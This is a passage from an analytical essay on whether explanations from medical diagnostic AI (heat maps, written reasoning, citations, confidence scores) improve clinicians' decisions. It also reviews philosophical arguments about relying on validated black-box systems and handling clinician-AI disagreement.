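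One of the biased models gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. The maps therefore seem to have been faithful to what the model relied on, and any clinician could see that they highlighted the bones and not the lungs. But clinicians also had to realise what this implied about the output, and some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour suggests that clinicians may not understand what such an explanation means.

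The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore does not prove that heat maps are useless against bias, because at the top of that range they would recover more than half of the loss.

Heat maps add little in some trials with ordinary systems too. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% once they saw an AI prediction, and 88.5% once they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. By contrast, radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study gained 4.7 points from heat maps.

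The type of explanation also matters. In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the suspicious areas, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own. When the advice was right, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with the comparison image. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with the comparison image, a difference that could easily be chance.

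Physicians with boxes also spent less time on the advice and agreed with it sooner, whether or not it was right. The boxes may have worked by making physicians quicker to agree. A physician can take in a box at a glance, but using a comparison image means looking at two X-rays and deciding whether they are really alike. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either type was better than none.

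### Fluent explanations for laypeople and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in a larger experiment on skin diseases, which they described in a 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the experiment in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) presents it as a warning that explanations can be too persuasive.

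The laypeople had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about exactly ten of them. One group saw its diagnosis with a confidence score, and the other groups saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The changes within each group, in percentage points, were:

| Shown to participants | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
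|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. That would happen if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge it. Written explanations had the best average only because five in six outputs were correct. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, written explanations would do worse than the plain diagnosis.

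The written explanations rarely described features that were absent. More often, they applied vague criteria to features that were only partly present. One explanation supported a melanoma diagnosis for a harmless but irregular mole by noting that its two halves did not match. A layperson could check this claim and find it roughly true, but would not know that harmless moles can also be asymmetrical. Being able to check an explanation is therefore of limited use to someone who does not know what else could account for the feature it cites.

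The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, drawn from 34 conditions. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. The plain diagnosis helped most and written explanations least, although the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong outputs had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

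In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's answer with it. That may be so, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it, because accuracy doesn't fall when a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, even though the AI has misled her.

The comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they gave correct answers only for images that the AI also got right, and found more of them among the students than among the physicians. But low skill can look like deference, because someone who ignores the AI and is right about one image in nine will usually miss all of the two or three images that the AI gets wrong. This may also partly explain why participants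 classed as deferential had lower accuracy before they saw the AI's answer.

More encouragingly, the physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right without AI (a correlation of 0.08), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49. A physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient or order a test, even if her first diagnosis is no better.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Final accuracy was about the same, but the share of deferential physicians was higher when the AI came first, by as much as 19 percentage points with written explanations. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the output. The dermatologist with the heel patient did this, so she at least knew that she and the system disagreed.

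### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Written reasoning seemed to help radiologists in another 2026 experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. A control group had no AI. The other groups saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

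Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group (interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Neither the plain diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy compared with no AI.

However, the groups did not receive equally good advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases with this format, 75% with the plain one and 65% with the list, counting only its first choice. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 cases could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the output was correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in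 every format, but this also removed many of the cases where the AI could have made a difference.

Spitzer and colleagues say the gain came from radiologists being better able to spot the AI's errors. Their figures support this only for the comparison with the list. The table shows how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's first choice. It gives a range where the figure depended on whether the explanation was also correct.

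| Format | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists agreed with its step-by-step answers about as often as with its plain ones. The reasoning mainly seems to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. They accepted these even when the explanation contained errors, which suggests that they did not rely much on its details.

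The poor result for the list is surprising, because the list resembles the differential diagnosis that Herrmann and colleagues find missing from heat maps. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options may discourage radiologists from thinking of a sixth. The list also ranked the options and labelled the first "best fit", so it still favoured one answer. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if a program made equally strong cases for two diagnoses.

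### Citations that seem to support the answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how physicians respond to an AI's citations. The AI, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers, then cites what it found. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

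Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Because Chanda and colleagues knew each physician's first answer, they could use two rates developed by Schemmer and colleagues to measure appropriate reliance:

- Among cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did she adopt its answer? (64.3%, or 110 of 171)
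- Among cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did she keep her own? (64.6%, or 31 of 48)

Perfect reliance would give 100% on both. A physician who always copied the AI would score 100% and 0%.

Both rates depended strongly on whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| | A source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to |
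|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept her own correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues see a safety risk in the lower left cell, where physicians gave up 15 of 23 correct answers. The risk is real, but physicians were sensible to give more weight to answers that seemed well supported. CORA correctly answered 92.9% of the questions for which most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the others. Relying on any useful signal like this will sometimes mean giving up a correct answer.

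The physicians made more errors by being too cautious, rejecting 61 correct answers from CORA that would have fixed their own mistakes, while they gave up only 17 correct answers of their own because CORA was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so a physician who copied every answer would have been right more often than the average physician who used it selectively. Copying could still be a bad policy for patients, because a rare error can do more harm than several common ones.

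The trial also leaves the effect of the citations uncertain. It did not randomise physicians to see good or bad sources, and the physicians rated the sources themselves. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have rated its source more generously because she had changed her mind, rather than changing her mind because the source was good. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and the two cells for wrong answers contain only 48 decisions in total.

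### Confidence scores and stated accuracy

Confidence scores have been tested less directly with clinicians. In the chest X-ray experiment with boxes and comparison images, physicians saw a confidence figure that the researchers had chosen at random between 65% and 94%, regardless of whether the advice was right. The figure had no significant effect on how confident the physicians were in their own diagnoses, but because it was random, this result is not evidence about whether a calibrated score would help. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, even the simplest AI output included a confidence score, so the score's separate effect could not be measured.

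A non-clinical experiment suggests that showing people a model's confidence can make them more confident without making them much more accurate. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports on 1,364 participants, some of whom saw a language model's answers and some of whom also saw its confidence. Accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 69.0% with answers alone and 69.9% with confidence added. Participants' own confidence averaged 78% in the first group and 85% in the second, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about nine percentage points to 15.

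A system's overall success rate also influences people less than one might expect. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes three more non-clinical studies. In the first, by Yin and colleagues in 2019, people agreed with a system 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Their agreement also responded to how well they saw the system perform.

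In the second, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a system that was 86% accurate. They were right 53.9% of the time, while a group without AI was right 55.5% of the time. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. This explains why they gained so little from it, but not why they did slightly worse.

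The third, by Dell'Acqua in 2022, found the opposite problem. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time and made fewer clicks. If clinicians react the same way, a hospital that switches to a more accurate system could lose part of the benefit because doctors would check its outputs less carefully.

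### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Studies of explanations measure at least three outcomes: how much clinicians trust the system, usually as reported in a questionnaire; how often their decisions match the system's; and how often their decisions are correct. The first two don't show whether clinicians made more correct decisions.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested a system that names the features behind its diagnosis and marks where they are. Dermatologists trusted this system more than an ordinary AI and were more confident in their own diagnoses when using it. This makes them more likely to use the product, but it benefits patients only if the dermatologists also become more accurate, or at least become more confident mainly when they are right.

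People's opinions of an explanation can differ from its effect on their decisions. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists rated the formats as about equally helpful, although the radiologists' accuracy differed between formats. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. One way to test whether clinicians' trust depends on an explanation's content is to give them deliberately wrong explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which the researchers shuffled the feature scores that accompanied the AI's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If clinicians trust shuffled scores as much as real ones, the scores cannot be helping them judge the dose.

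Some of the better evidence on explanations also consists of high ratings from participants. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%). One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps as understandable and trustworthy. In another, counterfactual explanations did best for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not experts.

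### Why the results conflict

Wrong outputs clearly worsened clinicians' decisions in Jabbour and colleagues' trial but made almost no difference to those of physicians in Xu and colleagues' study. The two groups' accuracy without AI probably explains much of this difference.

| Participants | Accuracy without AI | Outputs designed or found to be wrong | Effect of wrong or biased outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
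| Hospital clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | 73% | Half came from a biased model | 9 to 11 points less accurate |
| Laypeople (Xu and colleagues) | 70% | 17% | 15 to 21 points less accurate |
| Primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | 11.5% | About 21% | Almost none |
| Physicians in dermatology (Chanda and colleagues) | 71% | 12.5% | Gave up 17 of 48 correct answers |

The three groups that were right about 70% of the time without AI all lost correct answers, and the only group that seemed resistant had few to lose. Expertise may still protect clinicians, but a fair test would use a task that experts do well on their own.

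Researchers also disagree about when clinicians should see the AI's suggestion. Spitzer and colleagues cite work in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians form a hypothesis first. Both may be right about what they measured, because when the system is usually right, an early suggestion can raise average accuracy by leading more people to follow it, but can also make the system's errors harder to catch.

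The error rate in these trials is often much higher than a hospital would accept from a product. Participants who see an obvious error every few cases have reason to stay alert. A radiologist whose system is wrong once in 50 scans may stop looking for errors, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study seem to have done. A trial with 12 or 20 cases is too short to reveal this.

Clinicians in practice can also examine the patient, as the dermatologist could with her blade, which gives them an advantage over the participants in these studies. Physicians in Xu and colleagues' trial saw only a photograph, without the patient's age or history, and those in Chanda and colleagues' trial answered exam-style questions. In both trials, and in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it assisted, but none of those people could examine a patient.

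## Is validation enough without first-order evidence?

In three of the trials just described, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. If the same is true on the wards, a hospital might ask whether its clinicians need reasons at all, or only proof that the system works. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts two answers:

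- On the Validation View, a clinician may use a black-box output if the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices.
- On the Explanation View, she may use it only if she also gets a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it.

The two views conflict, and both could be wrong. A good average record may not be enough, but what is missing could be a test on the hospital's own patients or a second check of each scan. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviewed the published arguments and found no clear agreement on whether medical AI has to be explainable.

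### Drugs that nobody could explain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) gives the best-known defence of relying on accuracy. He describes an older ideal that an expert system or its user should be able to trace a recommendation back to known causes. But in medicine the causes are often unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. London argues that they can rely on a diagnostic system because it is usually right, just as they relied on aspirin because it relieved pain.

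London also objects on moral grounds to a blanket preference for simpler models, because a less accurate system leaves more diseases undiagnosed and sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests. He calls this preference a "lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) replies that such benefits are likely in some cases, because patients gain only from what doctors do with an output.

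Their reply works only if doctors notice far more of an explainable system's misses than of an opaque one's. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients with cancer, an opaque system misses 50 and an explainable one misses 80. If doctors follow both without question, the explainable system leads to 30 more missed cancers. If they notice a tenth of the opaque system's misses, 45 remain. The explainable system then does better only if they notice more than about 44% of its misses. The trials of explanations give little reason to expect such a large difference. But a hospital may not have to choose between accuracy and explainability, since Buijsman notes that studies have failed to find a clear trade-off between them.

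The comparison with aspirin has two weaknesses. Drug trials measure whether patients get better, whereas most tests of diagnostic AI measure how often the output is right. Developers could close this gap by running trials that follow patients' health. Even then, the output "melanoma", unlike a tablet, could contradict the dermatologist's own diagnosis, and she would have to reconcile the two.

### Reliability beyond accuracy

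Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask for more than a high success rate. They defend computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor can then trust the chemotherapy dose that a program calculates without being able to follow the calculation. They take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations by Durán and Nico Formanek:

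- Verification and validation: developers compare the program's solutions with known solutions, and its results with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only an artefact, such as a poor simplification.
- A history of implementations, successful and unsuccessful.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the system and what it produces.

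Durán and Jongsma are most interested in the last of these, because medicine depends heavily on expertise. They add that a system's reliability can differ between institutions, as it did for IBM's cancer program Watson for Oncology in New York and Copenhagen.

Expert knowledge can rule out a system that does well in tests. Buijsman's example is a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. However well it performed, it would not count as reliable in this sense, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. The same reasoning should rule out a skin-cancer system that bases its diagnoses on the hair around a mole.

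But experts can dismiss the face program easily because faces are all it receives. A photograph of skin may show a lesion, hair, ink and a ruler, and nobody can object to a system's use of the hair until they know about it. Researchers auditing five skin-cancer classifiers had to generate thousands of altered images to find out what the classifiers used. Computational reliabilism may therefore require someone to investigate what a system responds to, although engineers and dermatologists can do so before the hospital buys it.

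Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about whether transparency is needed. In their abstract they write that their approach "does not require transparency", but later they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Their main argument fits the first statement better. A heat map comes from a second procedure, so its user needs a reason to believe that the map represents the system, and a further explanation would raise the same question. This regress is less serious than it looks, because researchers can test heat maps, as the experiments with randomised networks showed. A reliabilist should be willing to trust an explanation method that passes enough of these tests.

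Durán and Jongsma also don't think a physician can decide what to do from a reliable output alone. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two physicians could both believe the algorithm completely and still act differently, each to be safe. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill.

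### Explanations for the patient

Holm's case for explanations starts from evidence-based medicine, which combines the best research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values. Doctor and patient make many of these decisions together, deliberating on the same information. In an example Holm borrows from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects. She will want to know why this is likely to work better than the alternatives, but her doctor can only tell her that the system is very accurate. Another article, *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, warns that black-box AI could bring back the paternalism that medicine has tried to leave behind.

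Holm accepts that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system solely because of its validated accuracy. He asks for more only where doctor and patient share the decision.

Durán and Jongsma would answer that the doctor has to explain the treatments, not the algorithm. They think a system threatens the patient's autonomy when it offers only one option, and that ranking several suitable treatments and listing their risks would remove the threat. This partly answers Holm's concern. If the woman learned how long patients like her had lived after each operation, and how well, she could make an informed choice without knowing how the program produced its ranking. She would also need to know which outcome the treatments are ranked by, since she may not want the one that adds the most years. Developers can disclose this even when the system is opaque.

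But suppose the system recommended the larger operation because the patient's records suggest an inherited mutation that makes a second cancer more likely. Survival figures would not reveal this. If the doctor knew the reason, she could order a genetic test, and the patient could use the result to decide. In this case, an explanation would lead to first-order evidence that validation cannot provide.

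Holm also argues that no output, however accurate, can settle a medical decision. A patient he calls Hannah might refuse the medically best treatment because it would end an activity she loves. He is right, but the same is true of a biopsy result or a program whose workings anyone can follow, so his point is not an argument for explanations.

### Explanations for the doctor

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, turn from what patients are owed to what doctors could learn. By critical engagement they mean assessing why a model recommends something, considering how those reasons bear on one's own judgment, and then keeping or changing that judgment. They illustrate it with three cases:

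- A doctor prefers treatment X, but a transparent model recommends Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, finds a genetic link to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind.
- A doctor prefers X and a very accurate black box recommends Y. She can keep to a plan that is probably worse or act on a conclusion she doesn't understand.
- A nurse senses that a patient with breathing trouble is in cardiac arrest but cannot explain why. A model agrees and points to the breathing pattern, which the nurse can look for in later patients.

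Lim and colleagues argue that the doctor in the second case risks her integrity if she defers, because she sets aside her own convictions. This seems overstated. A doctor who gives up a hunch after an unexpected blood test result has not betrayed her convictions, because the result has changed them. An output from a very accurate system could also change her convictions.

The first case makes a better argument. Lim and colleagues concede that the patient would have done just as well if the doctor had deferred to an opaque model. But the explanation gave the doctor a claim about a disease that she could look up, reject if it was false and remember if it was true. Researchers can also learn this way. In one study, a model linked patients' creatinine, a substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, to how they fared after a form of life support for cardiac arrest. Researchers then included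 creatinine in a new score for choosing whom to treat.

The explanation has to be faithful for this to work. Schaefer and Savulescu also co-wrote the proposal for a second program that composes justifications for a black box. In their paper with Lim, they compare a program that can justify any decision to a skilled rhetorician hired by a doctor to defend all her decisions. They argue that patients would be right to ignore the rhetorician. They count a system as transparent only if its own structure is intelligible or a second model represents it closely, and they admit that there may be no such model for the black boxes most worth using.

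So they claim only that transparency gives hospitals a reason to prefer a system, and that greater accuracy could outweigh this reason. The reason is weaker in an emergency, when a doctor has no time to weigh up an explanation. They cite a study of children in cardiac arrest in which each extra minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%.

### The output as a test result

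Some defenders of opaque AI think the debate misdescribes its output, which they treat as first-order evidence, like a laboratory result. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports one of their arguments, that clinicians routinely use MRI results without being able to explain how the machine works. A physician interviewed for *Building a house without foundations?*, a study of AI in intensive care, said "We just get a number" when making a similar comparison with anaesthesia monitors that run on patented algorithms.

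On this view, a clinician only needs to know how common the disease is and how often the test errs. Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 10% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 90 of the 900 who are healthy. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of disease by nine, raising the probability from 10% to 50%.

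This works for a blood test because the 10% is based on what the doctor knew before anyone analysed the blood. An image classifier is different if the doctor has already read the same image. Suppose she is exactly as accurate as the system and thinks the scan shows disease. Her reading has already raised the probability from 10% to 50%. If the system also reports disease and she multiplies the odds by nine again, she gets 90%. But the system may have reacted to the same shadow she did, in which case she has counted the same evidence twice.

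How far she goes wrong depends on how often the system repeats her errors. The table gives the numbers among the 1,000 patients.

| Her errors that the system repeats | Both report disease | Chance of disease | Only the system reports disease | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten (independent errors) | 81 ill, 9 healthy | 90% | 9 ill, 81 healthy | 10% |
| Half | 85 ill, 45 healthy | 65% | 5 ill, 45 healthy | 10% |
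| All | 90 ill, 90 healthy | 50% | Never happens | None |

The double counting makes agreement look more convincing than it is. A radiologist who feels 90% sure because the AI agrees with her may have evidence to justify only 65% confidence.

The probability changes less when she and the system disagree. If she reads the scan as normal, the probability of disease drops to about 1%, and multiplying the odds by nine gives the 10% in the first two rows. That 10% depends on the system repeating her misses about as often as her false alarms. If it repeated nine in ten of her misses but only half of her false alarms, the probability would be 2%. A manufacturer can't supply these repetition rates, because they depend on who reads the scans. A hospital could measure them by having its own clinicians and the system read the same past cases separately.

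The comparison with a laboratory test fits best when the system provides information that is otherwise unavailable. Herrmann and colleagues describe a tool in development that shows surgeons whether blood is reaching the tissue around a join they have just stitched. At present, surgeons can only check the stitches. Herrmann and colleagues accept the tool's output as first-order evidence, although nobody can explain how the AI processes its data, and they think the demand for an explanation should be far lower here than in image diagnosis.

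This concession is significant because it means an opaque process can produce first-order evidence. The tool differs from the melanoma classifier in two other ways. It reports a physical condition of the tissue, so researchers could test it in animals by clamping a vessel and seeing whether the reading falls. The surgeon also has no reading of her own that already includes the same evidence, so she can't count it twice. But that leaves her with nothing to check the tool's reading against. If it shows a good blood supply where there is none, she may leave a join that later leaks. She therefore needs thorough validation more than the dermatologist does, although she has less need for an explanation.

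### The prison yard

Butts (2020), in *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI*, argues that a track record, however good, is the wrong kind of evidence. He relies on a thought experiment from the philosophy of law in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. Each is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people who have written about the case think a court may not convict any of them on that basis alone. The philosopher David Papineau disagrees.

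Butts applies this to a tuberculosis program developed at Stanford that considered the type of X-ray machine used. He argues that even if 99% of the people scanned on "Machine X" had tuberculosis, no reasonable doctor would diagnose the disease for that reason. A black box might be using equally flimsy grounds without anyone knowing, so he concludes that medicine must not use black boxes.

But doctors use group statistics all the time. The 10% in the calculation above is one, and it reflects nothing about the individual patient except which group she belongs to. If a doctor knew that 99% of the patients scanned on Machine X had tuberculosis, it would be negligent to send the next one home untested. She would probably isolate him and send a sample of his sputum to the laboratory. Butts is right that she would not stop at the 99%, but she would order the laboratory test because it is cheap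 and might show that this patient is the exception.

Punishment also differs from treatment. A court that convicted all 100 prisoners would harm an innocent man who gains nothing from the policy. If a doctor treated 100 patients who each had a 99% chance of tuberculosis, one would take the drugs needlessly, but every patient who knew the odds would have good reason to accept treatment.

The evidence also differs in whether it distinguishes one person from another. The guilty and the innocent were all in the yard, so a prisoner's presence there doesn't distinguish him from the others. A program that examines the lungs is more like a witness who is usually right, because it gives different outputs for different lungs. If the program relies instead on which scanner was used, its output is more like a prisoner's presence in the yard, since it treats everyone scanned on Machine X alike.

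Butts is right that the clinician cannot tell from a single output which kind of program she has. However, her hospital can find out by testing the program on patients who all had their X-rays on the same machine. A program that relied entirely on which machine took the X-ray could no longer separate the sick from the healthy. The prison yard example is therefore a reason to validate a system on the right patients, but not a reason to ban it.

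### Changing what the system is for

Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter but argues that accuracy does not guarantee good ones. Among other evidence, he cites a finding that recruiters did worse with a more accurate system. He adds that after a mistake, a patient cannot challenge the reasoning behind the decision unless she knows what it was, and a hospital that does not know why the error occurred may struggle to prevent another. He admits that the point about preventing errors may be partly wishful thinking, because even developers who know the cause of an error can often do little except retrain the system.

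He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate one that people can understand. Current explanation methods also fall short of his standard, so strictly requiring it would keep AI out of high-risk medicine altogether. He instead proposes that hospitals avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, and gives two medical examples of better roles.

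In the first, a system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, rather than estimating whether the patient has sepsis. The clinician can then explain her diagnosis using only test results she knows how to interpret. This protects her better from a bad suggestion than from a missing one, since the system may never propose the test that would have settled the diagnosis.

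In the second, one radiologist and one AI system screen mammograms independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. A woman goes to hospital for further tests if either flags her. Buijsman reports that this saved a good deal of work and found more cancers. Such a rule can also increase false alarms. If each reader found 80% of cancers and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy women, and their errors were independent, together they would find 96% of cancers and flag almost 10% of healthy women.

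The skin-cancer system could have a similar role. If it returns "melanoma" for the heel, the dermatologist can take a tissue sample, and the diagnosis will then rest on what the pathologist sees under the microscope. A "benign" output is harder to use this way. If the dermatologist leaves a suspicious spot alone because of it, nobody collects further evidence, and the patient's safety depends on how well the system was validated.

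## What should happen when a disagreement remains unresolved?

A laboratory can settle the disagreement about the heel by examining a tissue sample. For many other disagreements, no such test exists, or the doctor has to act before the result arrives. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) sort the published advice for these situations into three approaches: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second clinician. They think each can be right in a particular case but reject all three as general rules.

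### Defer or overrule

The best argument for deferring to a more accurate system is that it is usually right when a clinician disagrees with it, as we saw from the success rates. A clinician with no special knowledge of the case and no time to learn more would do well to follow it. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, hold that a practitioner who takes her epistemic duties seriously will align her verdict with that of a superior system. They also worry that doing so would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine.

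Pozzi and colleagues count Grote and Berens as defenders of deference too, because Grote and Berens call it a reasonable choice when an algorithm has learned from the opinions of several experts. But Herrmann and colleagues cite Grote and Berens's article as a criticism of black-box AI, so it is a doubtful example of a defense of deference.

One objection to deference is that published claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. Another is that deference puts the burden of proof on the clinician. Bjerring and Busch allow that her practical know-how may excuse her for departing from the system's advice, but this assumes from the start that her know-how is the weaker source. That assumption is wrong for the heel, where the pigment that came away under the blade was stronger evidence than the system's output.

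The best argument for letting the clinician overrule the AI is that she can examine the patient, listen to the patient's fears and answer for the decision afterwards. Her veto also stops some AI errors from reaching patients, and patients may accept AI more readily if a doctor has the last word. The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association both want clinicians to be able to override an AI system.

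Pozzi and colleagues criticise the guidelines for not saying when clinicians should use their ability to overrule a system, since a clinician who dislikes algorithms could throw away good advice. They give the example of a roller coaster at the Alton Towers theme park, where staff overrode a computerised safety system in 2015 and five people were seriously injured. They concede that medicine lacks documented cases of this kind, and suggest that researchers have neglected the question.

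### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, propose a "rule of disagreement". A physician makes her diagnosis, and the AI then gives its own. If the two match, she may proceed. If they conflict, another physician decides between them. The rule doesn't require the AI to provide explanations or bear responsibility, and the hospital pays for another physician only in disputed cases.

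Kempt and Nagel foresee that some physicians will look at the AI's answer first and work backwards to a diagnosis that matches it. One remedy they suggest is software that responds only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis.

How well the rule works depends on the second physician. In the earlier example, the system is right in 95% of cases and the first physician in 85%, their errors are independent, and they disagree about 185 of 1,000 patients. If the second physician is right about 85% of those 185, the rule produces about 965 correct diagnoses, compared with 950 for the system alone. But she may well find the same cases hard that the first physician did, and the rule does better than following the system only if she is right in more than 77% of the disputed cases.

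Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, criticize the other half of the rule, which lets the physician proceed when the AI agrees with her. A physician and an AI can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both be wrong. A physician who treats the output as confirmation therefore has to justify doing so, and an opaque system gives her no basis for that. Jongsma and Sand argue that if disagreement calls for another physician, agreement does too. Every case would then need two physicians and the AI would save no time, which they consider a strong reason to reject the rule.

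They are right that agreement proves nothing by itself, but errors are much more common when the physician and the system disagree. In the example, the two agree about 815 patients and are both wrong about seven or eight of them, or less than 1%. Even if she were wrong whenever the system was, both would be wrong in only 50 of 900 agreements, or about 6%. In the disputed cases, she is wrong at least three times in four, so it makes sense to have a second physician review those. A hospital could also have the second physician review a random sample of the agreements to see how often the first physician and the system are both wrong.

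### A small clot in the lung

A tie-break assumes that one of the two answers is correct. Pozzi and colleagues describe a case in which that is not clear. A 75-year-old patient with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, but it is small and lies in a minor branch.

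An untreated acute pulmonary embolism can be fatal in up to 30% of cases. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing but can cause serious bleeding. Clots as small as this one may not always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

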